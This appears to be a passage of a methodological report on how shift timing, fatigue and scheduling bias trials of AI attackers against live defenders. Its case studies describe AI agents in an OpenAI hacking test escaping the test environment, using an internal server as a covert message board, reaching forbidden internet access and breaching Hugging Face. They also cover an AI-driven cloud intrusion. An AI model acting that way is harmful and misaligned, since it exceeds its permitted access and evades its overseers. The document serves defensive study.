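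Hugging Face's tools detected the attack. Its monitoring used a language model to separate real signals from routine noise, and the company credits the correlation of those signals with exposing the intrusion. Later summaries of its timeline disagree about what went wrong. noze says the signals were not correlated, so nobody could see the attack as a whole while it was under way. Hatagale, in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)*, reports that the tools combined the signals into a coherent warning but did not raise its severity or page the on-call team. TryHackMe, a security training company, gives the same account, which fits Hugging Face's first statement better than noze's does.

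The difference affects whether the case can be used as evidence about fatigue. If the tools never joined the signals, an analyst would have had to recognise the attack from fragments, which is hard even when fully alert. If the tools joined the signals but set the severity too low, the fault was in the rule that decides when to wake people. Either failure could have happened without an analyst looking at the decisive alert and missing it.

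Such a rule works like a response criterion built into software. It can be too strict, but it doesn't get stricter as the night goes on. The same alert with the same severity would presumably not have paged anyone on a Tuesday morning either, though someone already at work might have come across it in the queue.

The volume of activity also made the attack hard to recognise, and would have done so even for a rested team. In the timeline extracts in skybrian-links' *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, the company describes having to connect thousands of weak signals across several systems while the agents kept trying new routes. Most of the agents' actions led nowhere, which made the successful ones hard to pick out.

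After the attack, Hugging Face changed its alerting so that a serious signal reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week. This suggests its weekend paging had been inadequate, but the company didn't say how long weekend alerts used to take to reach someone. It also thanked staff who had "responded around the clock". Tiredness seems most likely at this stage, when they had to remove the intruders, replace credentials and rebuild machines. The attack had been discovered by then, so any mistakes would have affected recovery rather than detection.

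### Three weekend alerts at OpenAI

OpenAI describes three alerts, before and after the break-in, that gave its own defenders a chance to notice what the agents were doing. All three happened to fall on a weekend.

On Saturday 27 June, a monitoring tool detected a scan for open ports inside the research network. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run and saw that the agents were using Artifactory as an improvised message board and as a route to other machines. The on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. On Sunday 5 July, after the agents' traffic had made Artifactory unavailable, another alert led responders to an unauthorised user account and signs of a full compromise. They took the service offline later that day.

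The third alert came on Sunday 19 July at 12:03 UTC, six days after the agents lost access to Hugging Face. Responders began stopping the active runs at 17:37, five and a half hours later. In the meantime, agents read 956 stored secrets and took control of an underlying machine. The alert arrived at 5:03 a.m. in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based, so part of the delay could have been the time it took to wake someone. It could equally have been time spent investigating or finding someone with the authority to stop the tests.

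The June alert is the most informative of the three because the people who received it investigated and correctly identified its source. However, they misjudged how serious it was. They may have been tired, but a simpler explanation is that strange behaviour by an AI agent in a hacking test looked like part of the test. An internal team had also observed the agents' message board and forbidden internet access around 26 May, a Tuesday, and the leaders responsible for incident response still did not learn how significant those messages were. If people underestimated the same sign on a weekday, the weekend can't fully explain the mistake in June.

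OpenAI has since connected its monitoring of agents' reasoning to a system that pages staff at any hour for the most severe alerts. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. In June, uncertainty or a mild view of the risk was enough for the run to continue, whereas responders now need positive evidence to let a run go on. The new rule should help tired responders as much as rested ones, though it would also interrupt more experiments.

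OpenAI estimates, in hindsight, that its own new monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. Counting back from Saturday at 04:38 UTC, the page would have arrived by early Friday. The estimate covers only when the page would have gone out, and the June alert shows that a page does not guarantee a correct response.

### What the July case can and cannot separate

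None of these accounts measures how tired or attentive any analyst was. At Hugging Face, a delay could have come from alert rules that set the severity too low, too few people on duty, or something else about the weekend, such as slower communication between teams. All were present over the same two days, and there was only one intrusion, so the case can't show how much each contributed.

Hugging Face could learn more from its ordinary alerts. If low-severity alerts normally waited 20 minutes for someone to open them on a weekday and ten hours at a weekend, that would point to staffing. If they waited ten hours every day of the week, the severity rule would be the more likely cause. To find an effect of tiredness, Hugging Face would also have to compare how thoroughly analysts investigated similar alerts early and late in their shifts.

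The evidence about the agents is also limited, because Wijk and colleagues reconstructed some timestamps and had to delegate much of their reading to AI systems that were often unreliable. Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's response or check the claims in OpenAI's report. The evidence is therefore much stronger on when the agents acted than on what the defenders were doing at the time.

### Sixty-nine minutes on a Sunday

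An AI-driven intrusion can also finish before a defender has time to tire. Clark (2026), in *AI agent at the wheel*, describes one that the security company Sysdig observed on Sunday 10 May 2026. The attacker entered through a known flaw in marimo, a program for running code in a web browser, and took two cloud credentials from the machine. The attacker used these to retrieve a key to another server, then copied the contents of an internal database in less than two minutes.

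Sysdig concluded that a language model was composing the commands during the attack. The attacker queried a database it could not have identified beforehand, guessed the table names, and left a planning note in Chinese that translates as "See what else we can do". Eight sessions from six internet addresses ran too quickly for a person to have been typing the commands. The evidence for an AI agent concerns the later stages, so a person or an ordinary script may have carried out the initial break-in.

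Clark says the attack lasted under an hour, but the times in the same article run from 18:23:44 to 19:32:23 UTC, or 69 minutes. The attacker paused for 48 minutes between the end of the first session and the first use of the stolen credentials, and so was active for about 21 minutes. The final stage, from the first use of the credentials to the last database query, took less than six minutes.

The final stage lasted six minutes, less than the 10 to 20 minutes *SherAgent* gives for investigating one high-severity alert. An analyst who opened the right alert at the start of that stage might still have been looking up internet addresses when it ended. The pause offered a better opportunity, because an analyst who promptly investigated the first break-in could have cancelled the stolen credentials before anyone used them. An analyst who returned from a break ten minutes late could have lost much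 of that opportunity, even with no decline in attention.

Clark does not report who was on duty or whether anyone tried to intervene. The attack took place on a Sunday, but about 29% of attacks would fall on a weekend by chance, so one example is no evidence that the attacker chose the day.

### Run length and shift length

The two cases overlap differently with the defenders' working time. The table assumes a SOC with eight-hour shifts. It adds a human-operated intrusion from Airbus Protect's *The 120-Hour Threat* (2026), in which attackers using tools known as Devman 2.0 went from a compromised remote-access device to control of the victim's network. The last column gives the chance that an attack of that length would include part of a weekend if it started at a random time.

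| Intrusion | Length | Shift changes | Chance of including part of a weekend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sysdig case | 69 minutes | 0 or 1 | 29% |
| Hugging Face, from first disclosure of secrets | 57.6 hours | 7 or 8 | 63% |
| Hugging Face, all recovered actions | 107.8 hours | 13 or 14 | 93% |
| Devman 2.0 | 120 hours | 15 | 100% |

An attack as short as Sysdig's has about a 14% chance of spanning a shift change. Usually one group of analysts is on duty throughout, in one condition, perhaps just after a break or at the end of a night, so the outcome can depend heavily on when the attack starts. During an attack lasting several days, both fresh and tired analysts will be on duty. Almost any attack that long includes a weekend, so reporting that it "took place over a weekend" adds very little. The whole Hugging Face campaign had a 93% chance of including a weekend if it started at a random time.

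A longer attack also gives defenders more chances to notice the intruder. If each of seven shifts independently had a 20% chance of noticing, the chance that at least one would is 79%. But real shifts are not independent. A severity rule that fails to page anyone on Saturday morning will probably fail again on Saturday night, and an analyst who has closed a case as harmless may pass that judgement on at handover. In the extreme case where every shift would miss exactly the same signs, seven shifts are no more likely to notice the intruder than one. Fatigue is less likely to affect every shift equally, because the analysts change and some will be rested.

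Attacks that use AI can take as long as attacks by people, or be much shorter. The Devman intruders needed about as long as the OpenAI agents, while Sysdig's attacker, who also used AI, finished in little over an hour. A long attack can still leave defenders little time to react at some steps. The OpenAI agents spent days looking for a way in, but went from running their first command on a Hugging Face server to administrator access in under seven hours, less than a single shift.

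## Run timing in trials of AI attackers against live defenders

The organisers of a trial can choose when each attack run starts, whereas in a real intrusion the attacker sets the timing. This lets them avoid mistaking the effects of timing for differences in attacker or defender skill. Published accounts of trials from 2025 and 2026 usually include the length of the event and the final scores, but rarely how far into a shift the defenders noticed each attack.

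### Student defenders and AI-assisted attackers

The closest thing to a public trial of AI attackers against human defenders is the Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams keep a business network running while volunteers attack it. Attackers brought AI agents to at least two of its events in spring 2026.

Qweary (2026), in *Swarnam at WRCCDC Regionals*, describes the western regional final of 27 and 28 March from the attackers' side. Eight student teams and a ninth team of 30 to 40 Claude agents, fielded by the AI company Anthropic, defended similar networks for two days. Qweary had built Swarnam, a group of cooperating AI agents that carries out attacks under a person's direction, and four of the eight student attackers used it. Qweary reports that those four got far more done than the others, but gives no figures, overall or by hour, for how often defenders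 noticed either group.

Even with such figures, the two days would be hard to compare. Technical problems held up the attackers' AI tools for much of the first day. On the second day, the organisers added an industrial control panel to each student team's network. They also told the attackers to stop reporting successes after the first day unless the successes were new or particularly damaging. The number of recorded successes could therefore have fallen on day two even if the defenders were catching less.

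*AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in The Star, covers the national final in April. Two of the attackers relied on AI so heavily that they sometimes went out for food while it kept working. During one lunch, an agent noticed new software on a defended machine, found its default password and broke in. Anyone timing attacks from a log of when people were at their keyboards would have recorded the wrong time for this one or missed it.

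Those two attackers faced only the all-AI blue team, which finished seventh of 11, while their colleagues attacked the students, so we can't tell from the ranking how the students would have coped with the same attackers. Qweary (2026) reports in *Swarnam at NCCDC Nationals* that the organisers assigned two to four attackers to each blue team for the whole event. This keeps the pairing constant from day to day, but a team's result depends partly on which attackers it was assigned.

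The attackers also changed as the event went on. Qweary started a second copy of Swarnam halfway through the first day and revised its instructions overnight. The last hours of the second day were "a full sprint". By then the students had been defending the longest, but they also faced the most practised attackers and the heaviest pressure. Their defences had improved too, and one team's new firewalls frustrated several experienced attackers. Because of these changes, a final score can't show how much tiredness affected the students.

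### AI defenders over hours and days

At the regional final, the all-AI team printed a message to the attackers that included the lines "I do not sleep. I do not take breaks." The attackers replied with a hint that some of the team's files and services might not be safe. The agents then began shutting down their own services, and many were slow to recover. Qweary blames the attackers' reply, although another attacker had just taken down the team's router. A graph of the team's working services would have shown a sharp decline late in the event that was not caused by human fatigue.

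Long running times can also cause trouble for an AI. Anthropic entered Claude in an eight-hour qualifying round in February 2025. Claude can hold only a limited amount of text at once, so the researchers had it write summaries of its progress to a file and continue from those. This generally worked, but in the qualifier Claude eventually drifted into "quasi-philosophical rumination" and stopped doing the job. The researchers don't fully understand why. An AI defender that has run for eight hours may differ from one that has just started, so organisers should record its running time as they would a person's hours.

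Start and end times also affected Claude's rank in two other contests, neither of which had live attackers. In one, a researcher started Claude 32 minutes late, and it finished 30th of 161 teams. Anthropic calculates that it would have come 22nd if it had started on time. In the other, Claude solved 13 of 30 challenges in the first hour, which put it in fourth place, but it solved only two more over the next two days and finished 39th.

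Matches between AI agents are often too short for such drift. Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, ran 23 matches of 15 minutes, in which each side attacked the other's machine while defending an identical one. Defending agents fixed at least one weakness in 54% of cases, and attacking agents gained access in 28% (p = 0.019). The researchers did not randomise or balance the order of agents, and acknowledge that order could have affected the results.

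They also treated attack and defence outcomes as independent, which they call a conservative choice. It is conservative if an easy machine makes both attack and defence more likely to succeed. But a defender who fixes a weakness in time can also keep the attacker out. One side's success then makes the other's less likely, and the test would overstate the evidence. Trials with human defenders have the same problem when one team's runs affect one another.

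Longer experiments control timing more strictly. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) staged 20 runs in which an AI attacker imitated one of five known hacking groups. The AI defender always started 30 minutes before the attacker, and sessions lasted about six hours in total. The attacker compromised the company network in all ten runs there, while all ten runs on a military network ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The fixed head start makes the runs comparable, but the experiment did not test how a defender would do against an attack that began in the defender's fifth hour.

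The time limit might matter for the military network. In earlier work, an unopposed attacker needed about 48 hours in total to take over such a network, compared with four for the company network. The researchers argue that a longer session would not have changed the outcomes, because the attackers had run out of workable routes and were scanning in loops well before the end. That argument is reasonable for these agents, but if an attacker were still making progress at the limit, "not compromised within six hours" would be more accurate than "defended".

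### Protection software that drifted within days

The clearest measurement of drift comes from a software product rather than a human defender. *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap* (Prinos and Brush, 2026) tested AI agents that choose settings for Microsoft Defender XDR, commercial software that detects and blocks attacks on individual computers. An automated attacker, NodeZero, then tried to break into an eight-machine network. Each attempt usually took one to two hours.

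The software restricts suspicious accounts automatically, in addition to following its users' settings. In a baseline test on 18 May 2026, it recorded 111 automatic blocks. Two days later, on the same network and with the same settings, it recorded 991. Prinos and Brush conclude that its behaviour changed over the nine-day evaluation.

Some of the difference may have come from earlier tests, because old alerts raised the machines' risk scores and made the software quicker to intervene in later runs. The researchers began fully clearing this history only after the second of their four pairs of trials, and they had run both baselines by then. The table gives the automatic blocks in the first and last tests of each trial. Each pair of agents shared one baseline.

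| Pair | Baseline | Last test, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Last test, Foundation-Sec-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 991 | 305 | 303 |
| 2 | 111 | 387 | 86 |
| 3 (after full clearing began) | 2 | 2 | 12 |
| 4 (after full clearing began) | 71 | 34 | 924 |

Clearing the history did not make the software stable. In the fourth pair, blocks rose thirteenfold even though the agent had only chosen a setting that was already active by default. If a trial had tested one attacker before that rise and another after it, the second would have looked much easier to stop. Prinos and Brush warn that one baseline may not represent conditions several tests later. Running the same standard attack at the start, middle and end of a trial would at least reveal such a change.

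The software's logs can also make defenders look slower than they were. For some rules, the logs record only one event per process per hour, stamped with the time of the first. Suppose the same process triggers a rule at 13:05 and again at 13:50, and an analyst responds to the second event at 13:55. The log would show only the 13:05 event, so the analyst would appear to have taken 50 minutes to respond instead of five. Organisers also need the attacker's own log to calculate how quickly defenders react.

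Changes in background activity could also hide the effects of tiredness. *Automated Cyber Attack & Defense Logs from ADS-24/Crate* describes two-hour recordings of a practice network with no attacker. The average false-alarm probability for each possible attack step was 1.7% without simulated users and 3.3% with them. If simulated staff stop work at five, evening defenders have fewer false alarms to work through.

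### A range without defenders

*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute on 1 December 2026, reports that both OpenAI models broke into the institute's hardest simulated network in every completed run. No security team was watching, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out, so the result provides no catch rate. An earlier report by the institute said its test networks lacked features including active defenders, defensive tools and penalties for setting off alerts.

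The result is still useful for planning a trial with human defenders. GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run took 5 hours 18 minutes, according to Thesis9. If a blue team worked eight-hour shifts, a run of that length starting at a random time would have a 66% chance of crossing a shift change. Defenders who interfered with the attacker would probably make the run longer.

Public trials of AI attackers against working professionals are hard to find, but large exercises already have some of what such a trial would need. Garside, writing for the security company Elastic, describes Defence Cyber Marvel 2026, a UK exercise in which blue teams protect their networks from live attackers. A separate white team monitors and scores both sides, and attack detection is part of the score. Such an exercise could produce catch rates by hour if the white team also logged when each attack began, when someone noticed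 it and how long that person had been on duty.

### From a missed alert to a missed attack

A small change in how often defenders notice an alert can produce a large change in the catch rate, or almost none, depending on how many alerts an attack sets off. Suppose a run raises k alerts before the attacker reaches its goal, and the defenders notice them with probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₖ. If these chances are independent, the attacker escapes notice only when the defenders miss every alert, so

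P(catch) = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₖ)

The table compares defenders early in a shift, when they notice each alert with a probability of 0.30, with defenders late in a shift, when the probability is 0.20. Both probabilities are invented.

| Alerts before the goal | Catch rate early | Catch rate late | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 20% | 10 |
| 3 | 66% | 49% | 17 |
| 10 | 97% | 89% | 8 |
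| 20 | 99.9% | 98.8% | 1 |

With 20 alerts, the decline hardly affects the catch rate but still slows the defenders down, so time to detection can reveal it. They would notice an attack at about its third alert on average when p is 0.30, and at about its fifth when p is 0.20. If alerts came 15 minutes apart, the decline would delay detection by about 25 minutes.

The assumption of independence is doubtful. An analyst who has explained away one alert will probably dismiss later ones from the same machine. Software may also group several alerts into one case, so that one decision covers them all. The formula remains correct if each p is the chance of noticing an alert after missing all the earlier ones. That chance may be much lower than for a first alert, but it could also be higher if small oddities accumulate until someone becomes suspicious.

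Suppose that in half of the early runs the analyst has already dismissed the source of the alerts as harmless and notices none of them. In the other half, the analyst notices each alert with a probability of 0.60, so the average probability is still 0.30. Late in the shift, the analyst dismisses the source in two-thirds of runs, and the average falls to 0.20. With 20 alerts, the catch rate is now 50% early and 33% late. The difference is again 17 points, compared with one point under the independent model. Timing can therefore affect the catch rate even when an attacker triggers many alerts, if defenders tend to ignore the same source throughout a run.

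### Two equal attackers, 17 points apart

Suppose two AI systems, A and B, are equally hard to detect and each sets off three alerts. The organisers always run A in the first hours of the shift and B in the last. On the figures above, the defenders catch A in 66% of runs and B in 49%. B appears much stealthier, but only because the defenders are less likely to catch an attack late in the shift.

The number of runs needed to detect a gap between two catch rates, P₁ and P₂, is approximately

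n = 7.85 × [P₁(1 − P₁) + P₂(1 − P₂)] / (P₁ − P₂)²

for each system. The factor of 7.85 corresponds to an 80% chance of finding the difference (the power) with a test at the 5% level. For catch rates of 65.7% and 48.8%, n is about 131. At two hours a run, one after another, the 262 runs would fill more than 65 eight-hour shifts.

With 20 runs per system, the 95% margin of error would be about 30 points either way, so most readers would rightly treat a 17-point gap as uncertain. More runs would shrink the margin but would not reduce the bias from bad timing. With 131 runs per system, the badly timed trial would have an 80% chance of showing a significant difference between two equal systems, and readers would be more likely to believe that false result because the trial was larger.

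The calculation also requires independent runs, and ten runs by the same system against one team are not independent because the team's skill and habits affect all ten. If runs against the same team have a correlation of 0.1, the usual adjustment multiplies the required number by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.1 = 1.9, giving about 250 runs per system. This increase applies when each team meets only one of the systems. If every team meets both equally often, lasting differences between teams largely cancel out.

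### Random starts and crossover

Choosing start times at random prevents the organisers from favouring one system, but a small trial can still end up unbalanced by chance. Suppose there are four early and four late slots, and the organisers randomly assign four of the eight to system A and the rest to system B. Nearly half of the possible draws (34 of 70) give one system at least three of the four early slots. A three-to-one split of the early slots would produce a false gap of about eight points between A and B.

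Randomising within blocks avoids this. A block might be one team's working day, with one early run and one late run. The organisers toss a coin to decide which system goes first, then reverse the order on the next day. They also vary the start time within each period, since defenders who learn that attacks begin at nine and three will watch more closely then. Some periods should contain no attack, so the team can't assume one is always under way and the organisers can count false reports.

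With two teams and two days, the schedule could look like this:

| | Day 1, early | Day 1, late | Day 2, early | Day 2, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team 1 | A | B | B | A |
| Team 2 | B | A | A | B |

In this crossover design, each team faces each system once early and once late, so its results against one system can be compared with its own results against the other. The order also balances the effect of learning, which can hide fatigue in long exercises. Team 1 faces A in its first and fourth runs and B in its second and third, so steady improvement from run to run helps it equally against both. If improvement is rapid at first and then slows, Team 1's results are slightly biased against one system and Team 2's against the other, but averaging the two teams' results cancels these biases.

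Under this design, teams can still use what they learned in an earlier run. A team that has just investigated attacker A may recognise attacker B's methods, while experience with B may help less against A. Changing the network layout and the attacker's goal between runs would reduce this effect. Organisers can check for any remaining effect by comparing each team's first run, before it has faced the other attacker, though this uses only a fraction of the data.

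This schedule makes the comparison between A and B fair, but it does not measure tiredness accurately, because the early run each day always comes before the late one. To separate time on shift from time of day, half the defenders could start at 8 a.m. and half at noon. At 2 p.m., the first group would have worked six hours and the second two. The noon group may have slept longer, so the organisers should also ask when each person woke up.

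### Handovers, long runs and test signals

A shift handover can lose information or bring in a fresh view, so it should affect both systems equally. If runs are short, organisers can schedule each one to finish before the shift changes. In longer trials, they can hold handovers at fixed times, using the same written form, and record which cases and suspicions the outgoing analysts passed on.

Excluding every run that crosses a handover would be a mistake, because it would remove the runs in which the defence did most to slow the attacker. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026), an AI defender lengthened the time an AI attacker needed to compromise a network from 4 hours 11 minutes to 12 hours 9 minutes. On eight-hour shifts, about half of the shorter runs and all of the longer ones would cross a handover.

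The organisers can randomise only the start of a run. The timing of later alerts depends on how fast the AI attacker works and what the defenders do, both of which are part of what the trial measures. The fairest main comparison therefore includes every run and groups them by planned start time, even if some finish much later than expected. Alert times can then help explain the result.

Organisers could track the defenders separately from the attackers by planting harmless test signals at random times throughout the shift. These would be a standard set of alerts, each with matching records behind it. If defenders notice fewer of them in the seventh hour, the attacker can't be the reason. Detecting a fall from 30% to 20% in the share noticed would take about 290 test signals in each period. This is more than the 131 runs, but a signal takes minutes to judge, while an attack can take hours.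 Eight analysts could judge that many in ten days if each received three or four per period.

Test signals also change the work they measure. They make suspicious events more common, which may keep defenders more willing to report them, as planted threats seem to do in airport screening. But defenders who learn that odd alerts are usually tests may dismiss a real attack. The schedule of test signals should therefore be the same for both systems. Including some days without test signals would show whether the signals affect the catch rate.

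### A model with terms for hour, day and defender

Once the schedule is balanced, a statistical model can use the remaining variation. A mixed-effects model combines effects that apply to everyone, such as hours on shift, with a separate adjustment for each team or person. A simple version is

log[P / (1 − P)] = β₀ + β₁ × system + β₂ × hour + β₃ × day + u

Here P is the probability of a catch, and P / (1 − P) is the odds. "System" is 0 for A and 1 for B, "hour" is the time since the defenders' shift began, and "day" is the day of the trial, which mainly accounts for learning. The last term, u, is each team's lasting advantage or disadvantage. The model treats the values of u as draws from a bell curve, so it doesn't count ten failures by one weak team as independent.

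In the example with three alerts, the catch rate falls from 66% to 49% and the odds halve. If five hours separate the early and late runs, β₂ is about −0.14 per hour. In the model, the log-odds fall in a straight line over time, which may be wrong if defenders get worse quickly and then level off. With enough runs, organisers can replace the line with a separate estimate for each part of the shift.

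If A always ran early and B always ran late, no statistical model can separate the effect of the system from the effect of the hour, because both terms divide the runs in the same way. A trial with only three or four teams has a milder version of this problem, since it has too little data to estimate how much teams differ in general.

The effect of the hour may also differ between systems. If system A sets off 20 alerts per run and system B sets off three, the gap between their catch rates under the independent model is 34 percentage points early in the shift and 50 late. The analysis then needs a system-by-hour interaction term. Organisers should report the gap at each time, because a single average would depend on how many early and late runs they scheduled.

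The AI Security Institute has published two statistical tools for AI evaluations that are relevant to these problems. HiBayES fits hierarchical models, in which results belong to groups such as tasks or, here, teams. optstop continues testing where results are uncertain and stops where they are precise enough. In a trial with people, a stopping rule should apply to complete blocks. If it ended A's runs but let B's continue, B would face the defenders later in the trial, when they were more experienced or more tired.

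### Replaying a recorded attack

An AI attacker seldom takes the same route twice, so one run may be harder to detect than the next even when the system is unchanged. The security company Dreadnode dealt with this by replaying recorded attacks when testing its own AI defender. After a live attack, its software saves what the attacker did and the state of the network, then replays the recorded logs to the defender at their original pace. If the developers change the defender and its score rises, the rise can't be due to an easier attack.

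Scorers can also use the saved record of the attack as an answer key, so they don't have to guess in advance what the defender should find. In a demonstration, some detections appeared only after the attack had finished, too late to count towards a catch rate.

Dreadnode's defender only reads logs and suggests what to do, so it can be tested on a replay of a recorded attack. A person in a SOC may disable an account or disconnect a machine. The recorded attacker would keep using the disabled account, and the defender would soon see that the network was not real. An analyst might also query a machine for data that the recording doesn't contain, or phone its owner. A replay can measure whether and when people first report an attack, but it becomes unreliable once they intervene.

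Dreadnode can restart its AI defender without any record of the previous attempt, but an analyst who has seen an attack in the morning can't judge it afresh that afternoon. The analysts who see a recording early in a shift must therefore be different from those who see it late. With 24 analysts and 12 recordings, each analyst could see six recordings early and the other six late. If 12 analysts saw each recording early and the other 12 saw it late, the trial would produce 144 judgements in each period. The attacks would be identical in both, so on average their difficulty could not explain a gap between the periods. The trial would take six days if each analyst saw one early and one late recording a day.

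The recording must also match the time of day when defenders see it. Staff logins at ten in the morning look ordinary, but they would look suspicious if the organisers replayed them at three in the morning with new timestamps. Keeping the original timestamps would reveal that the logs were old. Organisers could record separate background activity for day and night and insert the same attack into both, although the attack might be easier to see at night, when there is less background activity.

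### What to report about timing

A catch rate of 57% could mean that defenders caught attacks at the same rate all day, or that they caught 66% early and 49% late. Readers can tell which only if the organisers publish enough detail about when the runs took place. Reporting the following items would address most of the problems described above.

| What to state | What it allows readers to check |
|---|---|
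| Start and end of every run, in local time and hours since the shift began, including runs that someone abandoned | Whether one system met fresher defenders |
| How the organisers chose start times, and the order in which each team met the systems | Whether learning or chance favoured one system |
| Number of people on duty, their usual working hours, their last break and their sleep before the shift | Whether staffing, habit or tiredness changed |
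| Time and form of each handover, and which runs crossed one | Whether lost context or a fresh view affected the result |
| Time of each attacker action, alert, first look and report, and any delay or grouping in the logs | Whether the alert came late or the person responded late |
| False reports by hour, including periods without an attack | Whether defenders became less sensitive or more cautious |
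| Changes to software, background activity and the AI attacker, and any human help it received | Whether something other than the defenders drifted |
| Time limit, and the rule for detections after the goal | Whether a different cut-off would change the catch rate |
| Number of runs and catches for each system, early and late, with margins of error | Whether the gap between systems depends on the hour |

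Organisers may have to withhold some timing details during a trial, since defenders who know the schedule will prepare for it. They can still write down the schedule and planned analysis before the trial and publish both afterwards. Individual sleep and break times are personal, so a public version might give them in broad ranges.
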